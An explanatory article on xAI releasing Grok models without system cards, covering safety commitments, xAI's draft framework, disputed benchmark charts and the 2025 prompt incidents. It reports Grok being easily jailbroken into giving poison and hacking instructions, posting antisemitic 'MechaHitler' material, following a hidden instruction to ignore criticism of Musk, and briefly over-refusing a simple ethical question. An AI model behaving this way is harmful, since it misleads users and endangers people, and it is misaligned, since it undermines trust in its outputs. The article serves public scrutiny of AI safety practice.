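# xAI's Grok releases without system cards, and what followed for its models, computing power and funding

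## Before 2025: what a system card is, and what xAI had promised

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on a series of large language models of the same name. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, and in July 2025 Grok 4, both times without a system card: the public report in which a developer sets out how it tested a new model for safety, what it found and which safeguards the model has. Other leading developers usually publish one with a major release. Researchers at rival companies objected, and the case has become a natural test of an old worry about AI development, namely that a company can get ahead by doing less about safety than its competitors do.

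### What a system card contains

The older name for a system card is "model card". Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages. People who bought or used such models had no good way of knowing where the models would fail. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and only further research showed that the errors were most common for groups such as darker-skinned women. The proposed card had nine headings, from intended use and training data to ethical considerations, and its core was a set of test scores broken down by group. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments.

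In March 2023, OpenAI appended a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI credited the earlier work on model cards, but explained that it was looking at the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It had more than 50 experts probe the model, and arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. Both names are still in use, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card* and its Claude 3.7 system card are the same kind of document.

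Current cards are far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and some parts are much more useful to outsiders than others. The passage on training is the least useful, because Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and synthetic data that outsiders cannot verify. Benchmark scores are easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the public tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders mostly cannot repeat these, but they can see which tests the developer ran, how the model scored, and whether the decision to release it follows from the scores.

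Safeguards are the training, filters and instructions meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A card's claims about them describe the product on sale, so a sceptic can check them by making similar requests and counting the refusals. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), for example, reports that the finished model refused to identify a person by voice in 98% of the cases where it should have, compared with 83% for an early version. Another part of a card covers what a model does under pressure or on its own initiative, such as misleading users, hiding changes to code or getting around monitoring. One public test, MASK, measures how often a model under pressure makes statements that contradict its own beliefs. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub, a website of summaries, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse on MASK than the older Claude Sonnet 5, holding to its beliefs less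 often.

A system card is a company's account of its own product. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house. OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers access to GPT-4o before writing its card, but OpenAI chose the testers and decided what to publish. Many cards also leave out safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half. Among models whose weights anyone can download, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found safety sections that warn of harmful output without describing a test method or any observed failure. How thoroughly a model was documented depended on its developer, and the model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Publishing a card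 therefore doesn't show that a company has documented safety well, and readers have to check what the card contains.

A safety framework, unlike a system card, is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what results would stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how developers usually name capability thresholds, such as the ability to assist in making biological weapons, and commit to testing whether their models are approaching them. A system card then reports the results for one particular model. Anthropic's framework, for instance, has a threshold called CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic reported its test results in the Opus 5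 card and concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. Outsiders can compare those results with the definition and dispute the conclusion, which they could not do with the framework alone.

### A custom, not a law

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the closest thing to a founding text for system cards. It lists voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023, including one to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports would cover safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Companies could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

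The words "within scope" limited the pledge to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched existing ones. The whole list of commitments was also voluntary, and the White House described it as a first step towards binding rules. California and the European Union later wrote reporting duties into law, but these took effect only after the release of Grok 4.

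Companies acted on the pledge. OpenAI, for example, began its GPT-4o card by citing the White House commitments as a reason for sharing it. But Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, a report for Fortune, notes that Google and OpenAI both released models before their cards. She also notes that xAI never publicly joined the White House commitments, so any promises it made to the public were made elsewhere.

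### xAI and the first Grok models

Musk's position is surprising because, according to Nolan, he has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation. He also co-founded OpenAI. He set up xAI "to unlock mysteries of the universe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Unveils Grok, Here's Everything You Need To Know* (2023), and its engineers had come from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI on safety.

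The first Grok arrived in November 2023. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised a chatbot with wit and "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The post gave scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and linked to a model card for what xAI called the important technical details. xAI also listed research directions, including resistance to adversarial attack, and said it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but the post contained no results from any safety test.

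xAI's own figures showed Grok-1 trailing GPT-4 on all four benchmarks. The White House pledge would therefore not have covered it even if xAI had signed, and the lack of a full safety report was not unusual for a model at that level.

In March 2024 xAI went further than most of its rivals by releasing Grok-1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1* that, at 314 billion parameters, it was the largest language model made public until then. It came with only bare-bones code for running it. Open weights let outsiders test a model themselves, but they don't reveal what the developer tested before release. Grok 2 followed in August 2024. Nolan writes that xAI also released Grok 4's predecessors without publicly disclosed safety testing.

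### What xAI signed in Seoul

Between those two releases, xAI and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists xAI alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and quotes Hendrycks, as xAI's safety adviser, welcoming the commitments as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

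The firmest undertaking in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA has archived in full, is to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if they were reached. In the extreme case, the signatories would not develop or deploy the model at all. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025.

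The text is softer on disclosure. The companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That phrase repeats the heading of the White House commitment on reporting almost word for word, but omits the details under it, which call for a report on each significant release with safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Under a separate paragraph, companies should be publicly transparent about how they assess and handle risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

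So xAI never promised a "system card" by that name, or a report on the day of launch. A launch post full of benchmark scores arguably covers "capabilities", but it is harder to see how it covers limitations, inappropriate uses or the handling of risk. The signatories had also agreed to assess risks before deployment. xAI could not easily argue that its models were too weak for the commitments to apply. They cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a lower bar than in the White House text, and a company that advertises its new model as the best available is claiming to meet that bar.

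The commitments' main weakness was enforcement. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed them but observed that hardly anyone checked whether companies followed the frameworks they already had, and that a basically meaningless framework might go unnoticed. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but three of them had yet to give the British government's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

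### What would count as a gain

A developer may gain by spending less on safety, because tests take time and staff, bad results can delay a launch, and safeguards make a model refuse things that some customers want. But a company with a poor safety record may lose business customers, employees and the goodwill of regulators, and may spend more dealing with its mistakes after release than it would have before.

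A missing system card is weak evidence of low spending, however, because outsiders can't tell whether xAI skipped testing or tested its models and kept the results to itself. After the release of Grok 4, Hendrycks wrote that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests these were and "whether they were done properly".

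Weak safeguards are a separate problem from skipped tests or an unpublished report. Anyone can observe them in the released product, and a company can have them even if it tests thoroughly and publishes the results in full. OpenAI, for example, wrote in the GPT-4 card that its protections were limited and in some cases brittle. Withholding a report on completed tests saves a company the work of writing it up, and perhaps some embarrassment. Skipping the tests could save weeks before a launch. Leaving the safeguards weak saves engineering work and may please users who dislike refusals, whom xAI had courted from the start.

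xAI's benchmark rankings, computing power and funding can show whether it came out ahead, but not why. xAI could also draw on Musk's fortune and fame and the posts on X, so it could have prospered despite its safety record as easily as because of it. Stronger evidence would link its safety record to its results, such as a launch that came earlier because xAI had dropped a test, or an investor or customer who withdrew over its safety record.

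Benchmarks measure what a model can do on set tasks, and rankings depend heavily on the tasks. In xAI's own launch post, Grok-1 scored 62.9% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 88.0%. Because such problems circulate on the web and may end up in training data, xAI also tested the models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam published after it had collected its data. Grok-1 scored higher on that exam, with 59% to Claude 2's 55%, but it was a single exam, which xAI graded itself by hand.

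Combined scores reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one number per model that is comparable over time, so it is the best common measure of whether Grok gained or lost ground. The firm Artificial Analysis also publishes a composite, the Intelligence Index, but scores from different versions of it cannot be compared. LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes between answers from two unnamed models, so it measures what people like, including a pleasing style. All three are most useful for measuring a model's gap to the leading model on the same date. They do not measure whether anyone pays to use the model or whether it is safe.

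Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run models. It limits what a company can attempt. Companies often announce much more capacity than they have in operation, and a large site may be partly idle or used for another developer's models.

The figure usually quoted for a company's finances is its valuation, the price that a funding round, a merger or the stock market puts on the whole company. If an investor pays a company $1 billion for a 1% stake, the valuation is $100 billion, but the company has received only $1 billion. The other $99 billion is an estimate of the company's future by whoever agreed the price. That estimate deserves more trust when the buyer and seller are independent than when one person controls both.

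## February to June 2025: Grok 3 is released without a system card

xAI launched Grok 3 on Monday 17 February 2025, in a livestream on the social network X. It called the model the "world's smartest AI", as Wccftech's *xAI Claims Grok 3 Is the World's Smartest AI* (2025) reports, and opened it to subscribers of X's Premium+ plan. There was a full-size model and a smaller one, Grok 3 mini. Both had a "Think" mode, in which the model reasons for seconds or minutes before it answers. A tool named DeepSearch searched the web and wrote up what it found. According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), Musk described the reasoning model as a beta in which users should "expect some imperfections at first".

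Two days later xAI published a written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). By then the company was extending Grok 3 to all Grok users, with usage limits, although both models were still in training. Developers would get access in the coming weeks. The post includes the complete code of a small video game that Grok 3 had written, but has one sentence on safety. That sentence mentions the Risk Management Framework xAI had released the week before and the company's interest in "scalable oversight and adversarial robustness", meaning ways to supervise very capable models and to make them harder to trick. The post reports no safety tests.

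*Go Grok Yourself*, a launch-week review on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Grok 3 had no model card and that there was no way to know who had tested it or for what. The reviewer added that OpenAI's standard was not much higher, since OpenAI had argued that offering a model only on its $200-a-month plan did not, for some purposes, count as a release. xAI could have made the same argument while Grok 3 was a beta for paying subscribers, but not after opening it to everyone.

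xAI did not publish a system card for Grok 3 in the spring. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, calls the card xAI published in August 2025 its first, leaving out the technical card for Grok-1. The draft framework was then xAI's main public document on safety for the first half of 2025.

### The draft Risk Management Framework

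xAI dated the draft 10 February, the day on which the frameworks promised in Seoul fell due. In it, xAI (2025) sets out two kinds of severe risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use it concentrates on requests that carry a foreseeable and more than trivial risk of over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Grok would meet such requests with "heightened safeguards". The draft lists three that xAI might use: training the model to refuse, interrupting the internal patterns that lead to hazardous output, and filtering what goes in and comes out. Vetted users such as safety auditors could still get answers.

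xAI then proposed to measure the risk with public benchmarks, and gave an example of a threshold for each:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%; best models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
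| BioLP-bench | Finding the error in a protocol | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of hacking | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Under xAI's draft, safeguards count as adequate only if Grok scores below certain thresholds, whereas other developers' thresholds usually trigger stronger protection. The example thresholds are strict, since GPT-4, a model from 2023, exceeds both of those for which the draft gives its score. A stronger model could stay below them only by refusing to answer or by lacking the relevant knowledge.

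That is also the scheme's weak point, because a model may refuse a plainly worded exam question and then answer it for a user who has found a way around the refusal. A low score is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could get out of the model. The draft says that people inside and outside xAI will attack the safeguards before anyone relies on them, but it sets no pass mark for those tests.

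The draft is less detailed on loss of control, and xAI admits in it that its plans are "not yet fully developed". One proposed test is MASK, and the example threshold for passing is lying in less than 50% of cases. The other tests would measure whether a model values power, the spread of systems like itself, or protection from having its values changed.

These numbers are not binding. The draft writes every threshold as "X", with the figure in brackets as an example, and xAI says it will choose the actual benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use in a later version. Even then, it might release a model that exceeded a threshold if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. xAI gives the example of a model that helps cyberattackers but helps defenders more. The draft also does not promise a system card. It says xAI "may publish" certain information, including benchmark results that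 it would share with "relevant audiences" after major releases.

The opening paragraph of xAI's draft safety policy limits its scope to "future models not currently in development". Grok 3 was in training when xAI wrote it, so the company's only safety policy exempted the model it was about to launch.

On 20 February, three days after the launch, xAI posted a second version of the draft that is almost identical to the first. The only substantive change is an exemption that would also let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search" (xAI, 2025). There is a fair argument for this, since refusing to repeat what any search engine shows protects nobody. But the draft doesn't specify how easy the information must be to find, and a chatbot can assemble scattered public facts into usable steps, which takes a person time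 and skill.

xAI's draft fit the Seoul commitments poorly because it left blank the core of the pledge, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. In March 2025, METR counted xAI among twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, but the count did not assess what the policies said. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded their content. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists xAI among the ten of sixteen original signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta and Mistral were also among the ten, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

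xAI had given itself three months to do better. Counting from the first version, the deadline was 10 May 2025, or 20 May for anyone who counts from the second, which repeats the promise. Both dates passed without an update. The next version, in which xAI (2025) dropped the word "draft", bears the date 20 August. AI Lab Watch greeted it by noting that xAI had "finally" published. Through the whole of that spring and early summer, no threshold of xAI's own making stood between any model and its release.

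### The scores and the disputed charts

With reasoning switched off, Grok 3 did well on the tests xAI chose to report. It scored 52.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, while the next best rival in xAI's table, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.2%. It also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 57.0% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and by 75.4% to 65.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The margins were small on other tests. Grok 3 led Google's Gemini 2.0 by 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and trailed it by 0.7 points on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

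The dispute was over the reasoning results. xAI announced that Grok 3 in Think mode had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, or 14 of 15 questions correct. The exam was so new that its problems were unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But xAI obtained the score with a method called cons@64, short for "consensus of 64", in which the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer is graded.

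Voting of this kind can raise a score a great deal. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts. On a single attempt it earns, on average, 0.6 of a point. Over 64 attempts the right answer wins the vote about 93% of the time, even if all the failed attempts agree on the same wrong number, and nearly always if they scatter. The model knows no more mathematics than before, but it has used about 64 times as much computing. (Voting can also hurt. Where a wrong answer is the most frequent one, the occasional right attempts count for nothing.)

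xAI's charts showed the gain from voting as a lighter area on Grok's bars, next to bars for rival models that had made one attempt. *Grok Grok*, a follow-up to the first LessWrong review, calls this "more or less cheating", though not lying, because the other models' bars had no such area. Interconnects' newsletter article on the launch, *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, is milder. It notes that shaded regions in OpenAI's charts had also raised questions, and complains that nobody could tell how much computing was used for each bar. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, another summary of the launch, also says the reasoning scores used a large but unspecified amount of computing.

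xAI did write "cons@64" beside the 93.3%, so an expert reader had fair warning. The text of its post gives no single-attempt score for the same exam, however, and that is the figure a reader would need to set Grok 3 against a rival's single attempt. Outsiders couldn't easily produce one either, because systematic testing needs the developer access that xAI had put off.

xAI's charts also left out OpenAI's o3, which was not yet on sale. OpenAI had already announced scores for o3 that were clearly higher than Grok 3's, as Interconnects points out. Comparing only products that people can use is defensible, but it means that "world's smartest" was true, at most, of the models on the market that week.

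Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, gave one of the more careful early opinions after about two hours with the model. He placed Grok 3 with Think mode around the level of OpenAI's strongest available models and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's reasoning model, which he thought remarkable for such a young company. The LessWrong reviewer's readers were less impressed, on the whole rating it a little below the best models. On either view, xAI had closed much of the gap with its competitors, though the disputed bars exaggerated its progress.

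### Five weeks at or near the top of LMArena

xAI's best claim to first place came from users' votes on LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena. An early Grok 3 had competed there under the codename "chocolate". Singh (2025), in *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*, reports that it led in every category and was the first model to pass 1,400 points. Its score was 1,402.

Grok 3 led the next model by only about 20 points. Interconnects equates that with winning about 51% of direct comparisons, while the standard Elo formula, which converts a rating gap into an expected share of wins, gives 53%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had also ranked first in every category a few weeks earlier.

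Grok 3 was alone in first place for about two weeks. In early March, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 entered the ranking at the top, and Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that an updated Grok 3 tied with it overall. A copy of the table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the updated Grok 3 with a score of 1,404 and a margin of error of five or six points either way.

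Google ended the tie on 25 March, 36 days after Grok 3's launch, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led LMArena by close to 40 points (Buntz, 2025, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*). *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gives slightly later scores of 1,437 for Gemini, 1,406 for an updated GPT-4o and 1,402 for Grok 3. Grok 3's score had hardly changed, but other models had passed it.

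Google, which overtook xAI, had also launched its model without a safety report, so the episode is a poor test of whether skipping such reports helps a company get ahead. Two weeks after the launch, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

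Interconnects considers whether weak safeguards helped Grok 3 to the top of the Arena rankings. Arena voters are thought to mark down models that refuse requests, though no one knows by how much, and xAI had set out to build a chatbot that refuses less. The article says it was too early to tell, and that sheer size was the simplest explanation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that xAI's researchers said they had used 10 to 15 times as much computing power as for Grok 2, on a cluster with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

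Timing is a more plausible advantage. *Go Grok Yourself* suggests that Musk may have hurried the launch to claim first place before GPT-4.5 and the full o3 came out. The dates fit, because with two more weeks of preparation, Grok 3 would have had no time alone in first place. But this is a guess about motive, and nobody has shown that xAI skipped a particular safety test to launch sooner.

### What outside testers found

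People who tried to get past Grok 3's safeguards succeeded almost immediately. *Go Grok Yourself* quotes an experienced tester who said he got past them on his first query with a trick he had already used on older models. He said Grok then gave instructions for making a poison and for hacking. A week later *Grok Grok* described the model as trivially easy to manipulate. Users with no technical skill had obtained answers about chemical and nuclear weapons.

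These reports are anecdotes. The testers did not count how often their attempts failed, run the same requests on rival models, or establish whether the instructions would have worked. A chatbot's answers about chemistry can sound confident and still be wrong. The reports are good evidence that Grok 3's refusals were easy to get around, but only weak evidence that the model made a serious attack easier, which is what dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to test.

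Karpathy found Grok 3 somewhat too sensitive on ethical questions. Asked whether a minor discourtesy would be justified to save a million lives, it wrote a page that in effect declined to answer. xAI had evidently trained it to be cautious about some things, but that caution did not reliably extend to weapons.

xAI closed some of the gaps within days. It could do so because Grok 3, unlike Grok-1, ran only on the company's own servers, so a correction reached every user at once. Some of the quick edits had nothing to do with weapons, such as a change to the system prompt that blocked results saying Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, for which a senior engineer blamed a new employee, as Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) recounts. Repairs after launch are better than none, but they left the public to find holes that a few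 hours of hostile testing would have exposed beforehand. The draft framework called for exactly that kind of testing, for models that xAI had not yet begun to build.

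## February to July 2025: how Grok came to post political and antisemitic material

xAI's quick repairs to Grok 3 reached every user at once, and so did its bad edits. In February 2025 Grok began to disregard sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation, in May it brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, and in July it praised Adolf Hitler. Each time xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions.

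### How the Grok account writes a reply

The incidents of May and July happened on Grok's public account on X. A user types "@grok" in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and the account answers for everyone to see, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

To produce that answer, xAI's software combines the post, the thread around it and the system prompt into one long text and passes it to the language model, which can also search the web and X. The model's training should make it give xAI's instructions more weight than a stranger's post, but nothing guarantees that it will.

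The system prompt can also vary. xAI later published its prompts, and the copy in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese post for developers, consists of conditional templates. For instance, a line about searching the web appears only if search is on. The code that fills in the template therefore determines which instructions the model receives, and a programmer can change them without editing the template.

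Developers edit system prompts so often because it is quick. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, explained that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model.

xAI says that it tests the whole assembly before changing it. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces a long statement xAI made in July, includes a description of the procedure. Staff first evaluate the language model alone. They then connect it to the @grok account and test the two together, including the system prompt, against the range of people who post on X. After release, technical staff monitor the account.

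### February: sources to ignore

The February change was one sentence in Grok's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to the user who posted it, quoted by Latin Times (2025), the sentence was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. It removed the evidence Grok would have used to criticise Musk, though it did not forbid the criticism.

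Users discovered the instruction over the weekend of 22 and 23 February by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation. With Think mode on, Grok displayed its reasoning, which mentioned the instruction. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its journalists reproduced the behaviour once, and that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning. The instruction didn't fully work even while it was in place. In an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for biggest spreader of misinformation because of his reach.

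Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and said that Musk had nothing to do with it. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the edit "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune. If that is true, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without a colleague's approval. xAI responded by removing the sentence, and Euronews' fact-checkers confirmed the removal.

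Babuschkin also argued that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Users did find the sentence quickly, which gives his argument some support. But the prompt also contained an instruction not to display it, which Babuschkin called a precaution against text accidentally appearing in answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

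### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed attacks on farmers and an anti-apartheid song. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised such killings, though Musk and Trump were both promoting the claim at the time. The replies stopped after a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts.

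xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the Wednesday. It described the new instruction only as one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". A version quoted in *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* ends with the words "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the baseball. As in February, the instruction controlled the subject better than the verdict. Grok's reply about Scherzer called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts and officials had dismissed it as "imagined".

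xAI did not name the person. Many people suspected Musk because of the hour, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes, but an edit made at 3:15 in the morning is hardly proof of who made it.

In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI also attributed this to the unauthorised change, which is harder to believe if the change was only about South Africa. A likelier source is a line in the regular prompt, which Grok's statement closely fits. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompts xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

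This time xAI went beyond a correction and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to a statement carried by IT-Online. It also promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and constant monitoring of Grok so that it could respond faster when its automated systems missed something.

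xAI published its prompts, which few other large AI companies did. In her essay *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, argued for public prompts with a record of each version. xAI made its announcement as she was about to send the essay out, and she added that it might be a good thing or might be "transparency theater that ends quickly".

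### July: from "politically incorrect" to "MechaHitler"

In the weeks before the July incident, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that its training data contained too much garbage. He asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

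By Sunday the account was telling users that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics connected this with progressive ideology in films. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reported the replies that day. That evening xAI added lines to its published prompt that instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could back them up.

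Grok's worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll, had celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok wrote that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it recommended camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. Grok also published violent sexual fantasies about members of the public, and Will Stancil, a user of X, invited lawyers to sue the company over them.

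Users had tried hard to elicit some of these posts. *No, Grok, No*, a commentary published on LessWrong the next day, warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to an answer. It also describes the claim that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler as a stretch, but only a slight one. However, the question about historical figures was foreseeably risky even without hidden instructions, and a decent safeguard would have made Grok refuse to answer it.

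Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the night of 11 July, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and gave a much more specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code "upstream" of Grok's account, meaning code that runs before the model receives its text. The update added a block of old instructions to the prompt that xAI no longer meant to use.

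The block contained eleven instructions. Most were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI said it had removed lines in turn and rerun the system to find which ones caused the harmful posts, and it blamed three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together they would lead Grok to match the tone of a thread, so that it would post hateful replies in a hateful thread.

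### Does xAI's explanation hold up?

The timing is consistent with the update being the cause. xAI switched the account off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, and Grok's praise of Hitler was posted between the two. By all reports available to the LessWrong commentator, Grok's private chat had kept behaving normally, which suggests the problem was in the code around the public account rather than in the model both used. The behaviour was also new. eWeek points out that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

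But Grok posted the replies about Jewish executives on Sunday, and the update did not go live until late on Monday, so the stray instructions can't have caused them. xAI did not explain in its statement what had caused those earlier replies.

One possible cause is the published prompt. Its lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were in force over the same days, and *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports their removal late on Tuesday. A user who tracked the prompts, also quoted in *No, Grok, No*, noticed a larger edit two days before the outburst that removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and search results. Removing them would matter for an account that reads X all day. xAI did not blame any of these edits, and it soon restored the permission to be politically incorrect, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather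 than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Its experiments may have shown that this line was not the cause, but outsiders cannot tell because the statement describes the experiments without their results.

Outsiders also can't check the lines that xAI did blame. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it, as he reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. So either xAI had stopped using those lines before it began publishing its prompts in May, or the public record was incomplete.

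xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" also drew objections. Solomon Messing, a New York University professor who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a change in the prompt. He told Engadget that relying on one line of a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Willison (2025) reports a similar argument from the programmer Ian Bicking, who said that a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so Grok's safeguards must have been looser. Messing and Bicking were both speaking before xAI revealed the stray instructions, which encourage such output more openly than the published lines do. Neither had tried the obvious test of running the same text on a rival model.

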